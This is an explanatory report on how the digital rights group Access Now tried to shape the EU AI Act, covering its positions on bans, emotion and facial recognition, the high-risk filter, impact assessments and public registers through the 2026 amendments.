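# Access Now's positions on the EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the final law

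## Access Now, the making of the AI Act and the first response of 2021

Access Now is an international organisation that works on digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy and free expression where technology affects them. Its Brussels office tried to shape the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI. This work began before the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and continued until the European Parliament approved it in March 2024. Access Now then called the law a failure for human rights.

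Four people founded Access Now in 2009, after Iran's turbulent presidential election that year, according to *Member in the Spotlight* by European Digital Rights (EDRi). It began as a team of technologists who helped people get back online while the Iranian government was blocking the internet. Access Now says it has more than 130 staff on five continents, a round-the-clock security helpline for activists and journalists, a grants programme and RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Foundations, development agencies, companies and individuals fund it. It belongs to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, with which it did much of its work on the AI Act.

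Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst with a doctorate in philosophy, was Access Now's main voice on the AI Act. Fanny Hidvégi directed its European policy, and Estelle Massé led its work on data protection. Caterina Rodelli, who spoke for the organisation from 2022, worked on AI in migration and border control.

Hidvégi also sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission before there was any draft law and published a set of ethics guidelines in April 2019. In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, she and Leufer approved of how the group grounded its principles in fundamental rights. They criticised the Commission for appointing a majority of business representatives and only a handful from civil society, and they argued that voluntary guidelines could never be enough. Two years before the Commission proposed any bans, they urged it to set "red lines" for uses of AI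 that nobody in Europe should be allowed to develop or deploy.

### How the law came about

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws such as the AI Act. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the national governments, then each amend the draft and adopt their own version. Their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on one text, which both bodies must approve. The dates in the table come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* and, for the vote of June 2023, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Timeline of Developments*. Access Now's timeline page misdates the proposal to 12 April 2021.

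| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal after three days of talks, the last of five rounds since June |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions |
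| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves the final text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The Council's position narrowed the definition of AI and excluded national security from the law, while Parliament's rewrote the list of bans and added an impact assessment for some high-risk systems. In *The EU AI Act Part 1*, an episode of The Good Robot podcast recorded in February 2024, Rodelli called Parliament's bans "a big win for us", though they left out the profiling of migrants. She described the Council as the main opponent of a long list of bans. Leufer added that leaks shaped the campaign. Someone inside the Commission leaked an early paper that discussed a ban on facial recognition, and campaigners learned from it that the idea had support there, even though the published version left it out.

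The Act has been amended once since, by the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Among other changes, the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a product such as a lift or a toy.

### What the Commission proposed

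The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, and the final Act kept this structure.

- **Unacceptable risk.** Article 5 banned four practices: subliminal manipulation that causes harm, the exploitation of people's age or disability to the same effect, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions.
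- **High risk.** Annex III listed uses in eight areas, among them education, employment, policing and migration. Such systems were legal but had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security.
- **Limited risk.** People had to know that they were dealing with a chatbot, a deepfake or a system that claims to read emotions.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters, video games and the great majority of other systems carried no new duties.

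Setting duties by level of risk is called the risk-based approach. Access Now had argued for a rights-based law modelled on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people rights over their data whatever the risk.

The proposal also divided responsibility between two parties. The provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The "user", which the final Act calls the deployer, uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. If a company sells software that ranks applicants and a university buys it, the company is the provider and the university is the deployer. The provider had nearly all the duties, and had to assess whether the system complied with the law before selling it. The deployer had to follow the instructions, keep logs, use relevant input data and report serious faults. The proposal gave no role to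 the applicants whom the software ranked.

### The statement of April and the submission of August

Access Now responded on the day of the proposal with *EU takes minimal steps to regulate harmful AI systems*. It welcomed the inclusion of a list of bans and the plan for a public database of high-risk systems. But it found the bans vague, full of loopholes and too few, since many of the uses that civil society wanted to forbid were only classed as high-risk. The Commission could later add uses to the high-risk list, but nobody could add to the bans. Access Now also found the enforcement plan unclear, because a new European board and new national authorities might overlap with the existing data protection authorities and weaken them. Drawing on the lessons of the GDPR, Massé said the enforcement chapter would "matter a lot" to the law's success.

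Four months later Access Now (2021) sent the Commission a 30-page submission. It called the proposal a "workable framework" that would fail to protect fundamental rights without serious changes. That was an offer to amend the law from within, and Access Now did not ask the Commission to withdraw it or to start again from rights. The submission dealt with six issues:

1. the treatment of emotion recognition, "AI polygraphs" and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical traits;
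2. the bans in Article 5;
3. the lack of duties on deployers, to which Access Now wanted to add an impact assessment before use;
4. the EU database, which it wanted to cover deployments as well as products;
5. regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which developers test new systems under a regulator's supervision;
6. enforcement and redress.

The Commission defined an emotion recognition system as one that uses "biometric data", a term that EU law reserves for data that can identify a particular person. Companies also infer emotions from heart rate or the way someone walks, which may not identify anyone, so a vendor could have argued that its product fell outside the definition. Access Now proposed extending the definition to any data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

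The proposal would have let developers in sandboxes reuse personal data collected for another purpose, provided that the new system served a public interest such as crime prevention. Access Now asked the Commission to remove crime prevention from these interests, arguing that police uses are among the riskiest and need more scrutiny than others. It also wanted authorities to publish every application to join a sandbox, and a yearly limit on the number of sandboxes in each country so that they would not overstretch regulators' staff.

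The submission relied heavily on a joint opinion by the EU's data protection authorities, quoting it on nearly every issue. Access Now disagreed with the authorities on some points. For instance, it opposed the exception they would have made for some health uses of emotion recognition, because it considered the technology a pseudoscience from which patients needed protection.

### Complaints and redress

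The proposal gave people no way to challenge a system that had harmed them. Access Now asked for an individual complaints mechanism like the one in the GDPR, and for an explicit right to be given reasons for any decision an authority reaches using AI. The need was most pressing with public authorities, because people cannot switch to another welfare office when theirs uses a faulty system.

In November 2021, a coalition that included Access Now widened the demand in a joint statement, which Amnesty International published as *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). The signatories wanted a right to an explanation, a right not to be subject to systems that break the Act, and a right to an effective remedy. They also wanted public interest organisations to be able to lodge complaints, each of which would trigger an investigation.

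The final law partly met these demands. Under Article 85, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* reproduces, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices the Act. The authority must take the complaint "into account" in its work. The GDPR is stronger because it obliges a data protection authority to investigate a complaint as far as is appropriate and to tell the complainant the outcome. The Act also contains a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on high-risk systems. Both rights are in the text as amended in July 2026, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The Act does not include a right not to be subject to an unlawful system.

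### Private standards

Access Now's other lasting worry was who would decide what the law means in practice. The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, and two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, turn them into technical standards. A provider that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then bear the burden of proving that the system does not comply.

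Access Now drew on the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius to argue that providers would follow the standards and ignore the law behind them. Civil society groups had little experience of standards bodies and little influence there, and Parliament had no binding veto over the results. Industry could therefore win weaker duties from a standards committee than it had from legislators. The coalition proposed confining standards to technical matters and leaving questions such as how to mitigate bias to elected lawmakers.

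The European Commission has a reasonable answer to part of this. The EU has used such standards for product safety since 1985. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials observe the AI committee and that it reviews every standard before giving it legal effect. Parliament and national governments may object afterwards, but the Commission rules on those objections, so Parliament still has no veto. Product safety is also an imperfect precedent because, as Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, nobody had ever used these standards to certify respect for fundamental rights.

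Later evidence supports Access Now on participation. Most experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful involvement by civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the standards work. When it asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts involved in that work, the Commission replied that it held no such documents, so outsiders cannot check the claim. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) responded to delays by asking for a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. It will not be clear whether the standards dilute the law until people can compare the finished texts with it.

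### The coalition and who drafted what

Leufer told The Good Robot that the proposal touched so many fields, from migration to disability, that campaigners risked working in isolation and contradicting one another. Access Now and EDRi therefore worked hard to build a coalition. Another reason was the size of Hidvégi's team, which she described in the European AI Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now* as tiny compared with the staff that companies, governments and EU institutions had working on the same subject. She named the coalition as the campaign's biggest win.

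Leufer gave an example of how it helped. Policymakers kept telling Access Now that emotion recognition was useful to autistic people. The campaigners reached groups representing autistic people through the European Disability Forum, a coalition member. These groups rejected the technology and the idea that autistic people's way of expressing emotion needed correcting. The campaigners told Parliament this, and according to Leufer, the argument stopped coming up.

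The joint statement of 30 November 2021 was the coalition's founding text. Ten organisations drafted it and more than 110 signed. Its nine goals included most of Access Now's August demands and added some outside Access Now's six issues, such as accessibility for disabled people and disclosure of AI's environmental impact. According to Access Now's timeline page, the coalition turned the goals into proposed amendments in May 2022 and divided up the drafting.

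| Subject of the amendments | Who led or did the drafting |
|---|---|
| Updating the risk categories, including the bans | Access Now |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Access Now, EDRi, European Disability Forum |
| Bans on biometric categorisation and on remote biometric identification; rules for other biometrics | Access Now and EDRi |
| Migration and borders | Access Now, EDRi, the migrants' rights network PICUM, Petra Molnar, Statewatch |
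| Ban on predictive policing | Fair Trials and EDRi |
| Deployers' duties and impact assessments | EDRi |
| Rights and redress | EDRi |
| Public transparency, including the database | AlgorithmWatch |
| Environmental transparency | AlgorithmWatch |
| Notice and information for affected people | Panoptykon Foundation |
| Accessibility | European Disability Forum |
| Military and national security uses | European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) |

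A third joint text followed on 12 July 2023, during the trilogues. Thirteen organisations, including Access Now, drafted it, and 150 signed. AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International later attached it to *Gewährleisten Sie den Schutz der Menschen und Menschenrechte* (2023), an open letter to two German ministers. The joint text repeated the coalition's older demands and asked negotiators to reject changes that the Council and Parliament had made, including the exemption for national security and a new test that would let developers judge whether their own systems were risky enough to regulate. The alliance has continued since the negotiations, and Access Now also signed EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026), which called on the EU to reject the AI Omnibus.

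The division of labour only roughly indicates whose idea each demand was. EDRi led the amendments on impact assessments, but Access Now had asked in its own submission nine months earlier for every deployer of a high-risk system to carry one out. Access Now had also called for a wider database on the day of the proposal, citing a recommendation it had written with AlgorithmWatch. Its position on national security is much more a shared one, because the subject was not among the six issues of August 2021 and ECNL led the drafting on it.

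## The risk-based approach: what to ban and who decides what is high-risk

Access Now opposed the risk-based approach before the Commission published its proposal. The Commission had announced the approach in a 2020 White Paper. A system would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector, such as health, and its particular use carried significant risks. Access Now responded in February 2021 with *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*.

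### The case for starting from rights

The argument runs in four steps.

1. Nobody may weigh people's fundamental rights against companies' interests. Rights are "non-negotiable" and apply whatever the level of risk.
2. A risk-based law has companies do that weighing. Risk assessment suits a company that is judging dangers to its own operations, but here the company would be judging dangers to other people's rights.
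3. Companies gain by understating the risks, because they want to develop and sell their products.
4. The law should therefore start from people's rights and oblige companies to protect them, as the GDPR does.

Access Now added that the term "risk" is misleading for the worst uses of AI because it implies that safeguards can always reduce the danger. In its view, some uses, such as facial recognition in public places, violate rights however carefully they are run. It also feared that dangerous systems would be classed as low-risk because they look trivial. One example was the widespread use of software that guesses people's gender from their faces, which misgenders trans people. Access Now wanted bans on the worst uses and a human rights impact assessment for all applications of AI, in which the developer or deployer would have to show that the system did not violate rights.

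An obvious objection to Access Now's plan is that duties should be proportionate to the danger. Under the plan, the maker of a spam filter would have to do an impact assessment, just as the maker of software that detects welfare fraud would. In *UNITED NATIONS*, an open letter to the EU institutions, Volker Türk (2023), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called stronger safeguards "necessary" where AI could do more harm to human rights, though he criticized the draft law in other respects. Access Now itself accepted that, after an impact assessment, some form of risk assessment could determine what followed from it.

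Human rights law also weighs most rights against one another. Only a few, such as freedom of thought, are absolute. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows proportionate limits on the others, which include the freedom to conduct a business. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and justifies the ban as a proportionate interference with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. Access Now was therefore wrong that rights can never be weighed against business interests. Its worry about who does the weighing is harder to answer, because legislators and courts set the limits under the Charter, whereas a risk-based law may leave the judgement to a company with money at stake.

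The GDPR also contains risk-based duties, for example after a data breach, but Access Now replied that these cover only a few articles. It quoted a statement by the EU's data protection authorities that people's rights hold "regardless of the level of the risks". In the same statement, the authorities accepted the risk-based approach as a "scalable and proportionate approach to compliance". Under the GDPR, the level of risk affects how much a company must do to comply, but people keep their rights at every level. Under the AI Act, it determines whether most of the duties apply at all.

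Many governments feared the opposite, that the Commission would regulate too much. In a position paper led by Denmark, 14 of them, including France and Poland, asked for high-risk status to be "the exception rather than the rule". Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska replied for EDRi and Access Now in *Attention EU regulators* in October 2020. They agreed that the EU needed an objective method for assessing risk, but argued that its purpose should be to protect people, not to keep the number of high-risk systems low. They also pointed out that the law usually leaves victims to prove harm. Someone who stays away from a protest because the police are using facial recognition would struggle to put a figure on the loss. Their reply was a good argument against a quota on high-risk systems, but it did not settle how long the list should be, and the governments' concern came up again during the negotiations.

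### From objection to amendments

Once there was a proposal, Access Now worked within its risk categories and concentrated on moving uses into the banned one. Access Now's *submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) proposed six criteria, any one of which would be enough for a ban:

- the system's purpose conflicts with fundamental rights, democracy or the rule of law;
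- the system poses an unacceptable risk to them;
- no technical fix or legal safeguard can mitigate the risk;
- the risk is likely to fall disproportionately on marginalised groups;
- the risk is so severe that even a low probability is intolerable;
- the system infringes an absolute right.

Four of the six criteria depend on risk, which Access Now had rejected as a basis for the law six months earlier. The criterion on marginalised groups is also very broad. Read literally, it would ban a system that posed even a slight risk if that risk fell mainly on disabled people.

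Access Now also wanted the list of bans to be as easy to extend as Annex III, to which the Commission could add by delegated act, without a new law. It suggested giving the same power over Article 5 either to the Commission, subject to binding opinions from regulators, or to a properly independent European AI board. The EU treaties are an obstacle to this, because they allow the Commission to change only the "non-essential" elements of a law by delegated act, and a ban on a whole class of products is arguably essential. Under the final Act, the Commission must keep Article 5 under review, but only legislators can change it. They did so in 2026, adding the ban on non-consensual sexual images and one on child sexual abuse material.

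Access Now's other demands on prohibited practices had mixed results.

| Practice | Demand in August 2021 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ban subliminal techniques that distort behaviour, with no need to show harm | Covers deceptive techniques too, but still requires actual or likely harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Extend the ban from age and disability to every ground of discrimination in the Charter, and to mental health, migration status and gender identity | Adds only people's social or economic situation |
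| Social scoring | Ban all of it, including by companies | Covers companies, but only if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban systems that infer traits such as gender, race, political orientation or sexual orientation | Bans inferences about race, politics, religion, trade union membership and sexuality, but not gender |
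| Predictive policing | Ban it | Bans predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits |

### Emotion recognition

The Commission had classed emotion recognition as high-risk only in policing and migration. For all other uses, it required only that people be informed. Access Now found this pointless, since the harm does not come from people's ignorance of the system. If police detain someone at a protest because software classified them as aggressive, the consequences are the same whether or not they had been told about the software, even if the classification was correct.

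Access Now therefore asked for a full ban. It cited a review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, which found that the science did not support companies' attempts to read emotions from faces, and a study by Lauren Rhue in which such systems assigned more negative emotions to Black people. It also pointed to Canon, which had installed cameras in its Chinese offices to let only smiling workers into certain rooms. However, Access Now would have accepted exceptions if scientists later proved that some form of the technology worked and did not undermine rights.

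The first draft from Parliament's lead committees, in April 2022, contained no ban on emotion recognition. By June 2023 the European Parliament had voted to ban it in four settings: law enforcement, border management, the workplace and education. The final law kept the ban only in the workplace and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere emotion recognition is high-risk but legal. Access Now blamed pressure from national governments for the removal of law enforcement and border management from the ban in *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, published days after the December 2023 deal.

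Access Now considered the safety exception dangerous because companies already sell "aggression detection" systems, some of which rate images of Black men as more aggressive than images of white men. A school could buy one in the name of safety. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* describes a January 2025 letter to the Commission from Access Now and more than 20 other groups. The groups expected companies to pass off emotion recognition as a health and safety tool, and they asked the Commission to clearly distinguish between the two.

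### Facial recognition in public places

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by their face, walk or another physical feature. The Commission's ban on live use by police had three exceptions: searching for victims of crime and missing children, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding people suspected of serious crimes.

Access Now wanted a ban without exceptions, for any purpose and any user. It saw no real difference between live identification and searching through recorded footage. The ban in the 2021 proposal would not have covered private security firms or Clearview AI, the best-known company in the field, which offered only searches of recorded footage. Access Now also argued that exceptions defeat the purpose of a ban. To use the technology in an emergency, the police must first install it, and people who know that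 it could be switched on at any time can no longer expect to be anonymous in public. They may stay away from protests even if the police never switch it on.

Parliament's position of June 2023 came close to what Access Now wanted. It banned live identification in public and allowed searches of recorded footage only to prosecute serious crimes, with a judge's authorisation. In the final talks, negotiators restored the three police exceptions in a somewhat narrower form. For example, the exception for suspects now covers listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three.

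Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the law, defended the result as "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Access Now replied that a ban with three exceptions was "anything but a full ban" and amounted to a guidebook for using the technology. Breton was right that live identification by the police is now illegal by default, and the Act requires a court or an independent authority to approve each use. But his description does not answer the argument about protests, which depends on the mere presence of the cameras. It also leaves out private users and recorded footage, neither of which the ban covers. The line between live and recorded footage is uncertain, because identification no longer counts as live after a "significant delay". In their 2025 letter, the groups asked the Commission to set this delay at no less than 24 hours.

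### Article 6(3) and the power to self-exempt

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, so it matters who decides which systems those are. Leufer (2025), in *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission’s Omnibus*, explains that under the original proposal, a product was high-risk if it met the Act's definition of an AI system and its intended purpose matched a use listed in Annex III.

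Article 6(3) of the final law adds a third step, which negotiators called the "filter". A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider decides this, and must be able to show that the system does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
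- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

A provider cannot use any of these grounds if its system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider that exempts its system must document its reasoning before sale, register the system and show the documents to national authorities on request.

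Annex III lists the filtering of job applications, so under the 2021 test all software that did this was high-risk. Under the final test, it depends on how the software sorts the applications. If it only files them by the vacancy they mention, the provider can call this a narrow procedural task and exempt the software. If it ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job, it profiles them and remains high-risk, even if a recruiter has the final say. The law firm Freshfields notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026, human involvement cannot by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Software that sets aside applications lacking a required certificate is harder to classify, because it could pass for preparatory work yet may determine who gets an interview.

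The rule on profiling makes the exemption much narrower than Access Now's descriptions suggest. Leufer wrote that providers can opt out "if they think they don't really pose a risk", but does not mention the rule. Still, the provider judges every borderline case first, and an authority may never check that judgement.

### Where the filter came from

The Council's and Parliament's positions had both included a version of the filter. The Council's text left out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's made a system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. Providers who thought their system posed no such risk had to notify a national authority, which had three months to respond. The final law lists the grounds for an exemption, which leaves providers less discretion over them, but it dropped this early review by an authority.

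In September 2023 Access Now and more than 115 other groups called on legislators to restore the Commission's wording. Their *Joint statement* warned that the filter would create legal uncertainty and that countries would interpret it differently. It also warned that authorities lacked the staff to monitor companies' self-assessments, and that honest developers would lose out to unscrupulous ones.

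Parliament's own Legal Service had similar concerns. According to Leufer, it found that the filter made classification highly subjective and so created legal uncertainty. Access Now called this a "damning negative opinion", but when Alexander Schmalenberger asked for a copy in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’* (2023), Parliament replied that the Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal paper dated 13 October 2023. Parliament's negotiators kept the filter anyway, and on 24 October they agreed on wording for Article 6 with the Council and the Commission, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). The negotiators had largely settled the matter by the time Türk sent his letter two weeks later. He too warned that self-assessment would bring "considerable legal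 uncertainty" and undercut enforcement.

The argument for the filter is that a list of uses also catches harmless tools. A program that reformats CVs, for example, has a listed use but makes no decisions about anyone, so full compliance would cost its maker money without protecting applicants. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, later published a study by the law professor Martin Ebers arguing that even the final Act is not truly risk-based. Ebers found too little empirical evidence behind the high-risk categories and expected overregulation and unjustified costs. The Council's presidency also responded to concerns that the filter could be abused, saying that systems with a listed use would be high-risk by default and that authorities could carry out random checks and order corrections.

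This is a good argument for having exceptions, but a weaker one for letting providers apply them. Legislators could have excluded the harmless tasks from Annex III or kept Parliament's early review. The fear of legal uncertainty has some support so far. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, found several examples in the draft guidelines that could lead to inconsistent application. Nobody can yet tell how many providers will abuse the exemption, because the duties it lets them avoid do not apply until December 2027.

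### Two tensions in Access Now's position

In December 2023 Access Now called the Commission's original classification "logical" because every use listed in Annex III carried duties. In the same article it still called the underlying risk-based approach, which it had opposed in principle in 2021, "problematic". The two views are compatible if the original list is seen as the lesser evil. With a fixed list, legislators decide what is high-risk, which at least removes the danger that companies will understate the risk of their own products. But in defending the list, Access Now was defending a risk-based law, and it was no longer making its earlier demand for duties on all AI.

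The same article blamed the filter on lobbying by "industry and state actors" and praised a group of dedicated members of Parliament. It did not mention that Parliament had voted for its own filter, although the joint statement three months earlier had named both institutions. Leufer acknowledged in 2025 that a version of the filter "made it into the European Parliament's negotiating position", and attributed this to industry lobbying. Parliament may even have wanted the looser rule. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 25 September, the presidency reported that Parliament wanted to give providers more flexibility in classifying their systems. The presidency was negotiating with Parliament, so its account may not be neutral, but it fits poorly with the idea that governments forced the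 filter on Parliament.

### Risk-based reasoning reaches the GDPR

Access Now had held up the GDPR as the model for the AI Act, but in November 2025 Leufer warned that the AI Act was now influencing the GDPR. Alongside its changes to the AI Act, the Commission had proposed to limit people's right to obtain the data an organisation holds about them, and to give organisations more discretion over which requests to honour. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted to make the whole GDPR as risk-based as the AI Act, and the French and German governments had just called on the Commission to apply the risk-based approach to it. Leufer wrote that Access Now had foreseen the dangers of that approach in 2021 but had not predicted that anyone would apply it retroactively to the GDPR.

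## Impact assessments and public registers

Access Now thought that the Commission left a gap by placing nearly all duties on the provider, because the harm a system does depends on where and how someone uses it. For example, a company that sells software for allocating school places can test whether the software applies its rules correctly. But it cannot know that in a particular town, a preference for children who live near a school will keep those from a poor district out of the best schools. The town's education authority can find that out. In its August 2021 submission, Access Now quoted the EU's data protection authorities, who had also observed that providers cannot foresee every use. It concluded that deployers should assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it, and that the public should be able to look up where high-risk systems are in use.

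Deployers often know little about the technology they buy, which makes it harder for them to assess its impact. Access Now's *Trust and excellence*, from June 2020, suggested national centres of expertise to help smaller companies with assessments and registration. The final Act relies more on the provider, who must supply information about the system's risks for the deployer to use in its assessment.

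### How the assessments differ

EU law now provides for three assessments that are easy to confuse.

| Assessment | Who does it | When | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | The provider | Before sale | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements, for example on data quality and human oversight |
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | Whoever decides how to use the personal data, usually the deployer | Before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk | The risks of using that data |
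| Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Some deployers of high-risk systems | Before first use | How this use of the system may affect people's fundamental rights |

In the school example, a DPIA would cover who can see the pupils' records and whether the software needs all of them. It might miss the preference for nearby children, which harms the poor district even if the software handles every record lawfully. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Access Now and seven other organisations, accepts that a good DPIA should consider all fundamental rights, but says that in practice most organisations concentrate on data security.

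### Who has to assess

In its response to the Commission's White Paper, Access Now (2020) first asked for a human rights impact assessment of every AI system, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted to develop or deploy it. They would have to reassess the system throughout its life, and people affected by it could contest the result. The assessments would be as public as possible, with any confidential details in an appendix for regulators.

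Access Now wanted impact assessments to cover every system because it saw a weakness in the GDPR. An organisation decides for itself whether its use of data is risky enough to need a DPIA, so it can avoid one by ignoring the risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* offers a way to reduce the work of assessing harmless systems, at least for public authorities. Authorities would run a short first check on every system and write a full report only if the check revealed signs of risk.

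After the Commission proposed a list of high-risk uses, Access Now limited its demand for impact assessments to that list. In August 2021 it asked that every user of a high-risk system do a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) or, where data protection law did not require one, a human rights impact assessment. Because the data protection authorities presumed that any high-risk system using personal data needs a DPIA, Access Now acknowledged that the new assessment would apply only to systems that use no personal data. Few systems are likely to fit that description, since most uses in Annex III involve judging individuals, which is hard to do without personal data. Access Now was therefore prepared to accept a DPIA as sufficient in most cases, although a year earlier it had written that data protection law could not deal with collective harms such as over-policing.

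The coalition's joint statement of November 2021 went further and asked for a separate fundamental rights impact assessment from every user of a high-risk system. Article 27 of the final Act requires one from only some deployers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, these include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, such as a private school or hospital, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Other private companies are exempt, even if they use AI to hire or dismiss people. Anyone using a high-risk system to manage critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply, is also exempt.

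A FRIA has to describe:

1. the process in which the deployer will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will do so;
3. the groups of people whom this is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them;
5. the arrangements for human oversight;
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

According to Mishcon de Reya, the deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult the people affected. It also does not reverse the burden of proof, which Access Now had wanted in 2020, because a deployer that identifies serious risks may still go ahead if it has described how it will respond to them. The authority can decide to intervene under other articles.

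Access Now had also asked for bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, to have access to every deployer's assessment. The Act lets them request documents they need for their work. Since the AI Omnibus, they have had to make these requests through the market surveillance authority, although they keep any power other laws give them to ask a company directly. EDRi and its co-authors expect this extra step to cause delays.

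### Why most private companies are exempt

The main argument for concentrating on public services is that people cannot avoid them. AlgorithmWatch adds that authorities hold sensitive data and make decisions with serious consequences. Another argument is the cost to businesses, many of them small, that merely buy a high-risk product. Some critics think the Act is already too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems.

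These arguments are weakest for recruitment. In 2020 Access Now adopted AlgorithmWatch's suggestion that a system's significance should depend partly on its effect on people's life chances, and contrasted recruitment software with traffic lights. If many employers buy the same software, an applicant it wrongly rejects may have few other places to apply. Legislators included banks and insurers, so they evidently accepted that private companies' decisions can matter this much.

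### What the public can look up

Access Now and AlgorithmWatch jointly called for public registers of AI in June 2020. They wanted EU countries to list every system in the public sector, along with its purpose, its developer and an explanation of its logic. Private companies would have to disclose systems that significantly affect individuals, groups or society. When the Commission proposed an EU database of high-risk products in April 2021, Access Now repeated the demand to list all public-sector AI, whatever its risk.

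In its submission four months later, Access Now concentrated on high-risk systems but asked for every use of them to be listed, including those in the private sector. It gave the example of software for school admissions. Parents need to know whether their child's school uses the software, so they gain little from knowing that it is on sale somewhere in the EU.

The database would also contain every deployer's impact assessment. Public authorities would publish theirs in full. Companies could redact theirs, but anyone could obtain the unredacted version on request, which would defeat the purpose of redaction. Access Now's earlier idea of a confidential appendix for regulators was more workable. AlgorithmWatch likewise accepts that authorities may sometimes withhold a full report from the public, if an oversight body can read it and the register shows that it has been withheld.

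Articles 49 and 71 of the final Act partly meet Access Now's demands. Providers must register each high-risk system in the EU database, which the Commission runs and which is mostly open to the public. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Public authorities must also register their use of a system and add summaries of their FRIA and any DPIA. They may not use a high-risk system that its provider has not registered. Private deployers do not have to register anything, so the public can find out that a system exists but not which companies use it.

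The register has a closed section for systems that authorities use in policing, migration, asylum and border control, including biometric systems used for those purposes. Only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can see it. Its entries are also shorter, leaving out the description of how the system works and the summaries of the deployer's assessments, so even supervisors have to obtain these another way.

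When negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, the Council justified its changes for law enforcement by the need to keep sensitive operational data confidential. This is a good reason to hide some details, since a suspect who knew how a tool worked might be able to evade it. It seems a weaker reason to hide the fact that a police force uses software to judge the reliability of evidence, because a public entry giving only the tool's general purpose and the authority using it would reveal little about any investigation. The secrecy also covers areas where Access Now considered AI most dangerous and where people have the least choice about whether it is used on them.

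### Four cases

The table shows how the Act, as amended in 2026, applies to four deployers, assuming that each system is high-risk and that the rules for such systems already apply.

| Deployer and use | Must it do a FRIA? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Private employer screening job applicants | No | The provider's entry for the product |
| Bank scoring customers' credit | Yes | The provider's entry, but not the bank's use or its FRIA |
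| Public school allocating places | Yes | The provider's entry, the school's use, and summaries of its FRIA and any DPIA |
| Police force judging the reliability of evidence | Yes | Nothing, because both entries are in the closed section |

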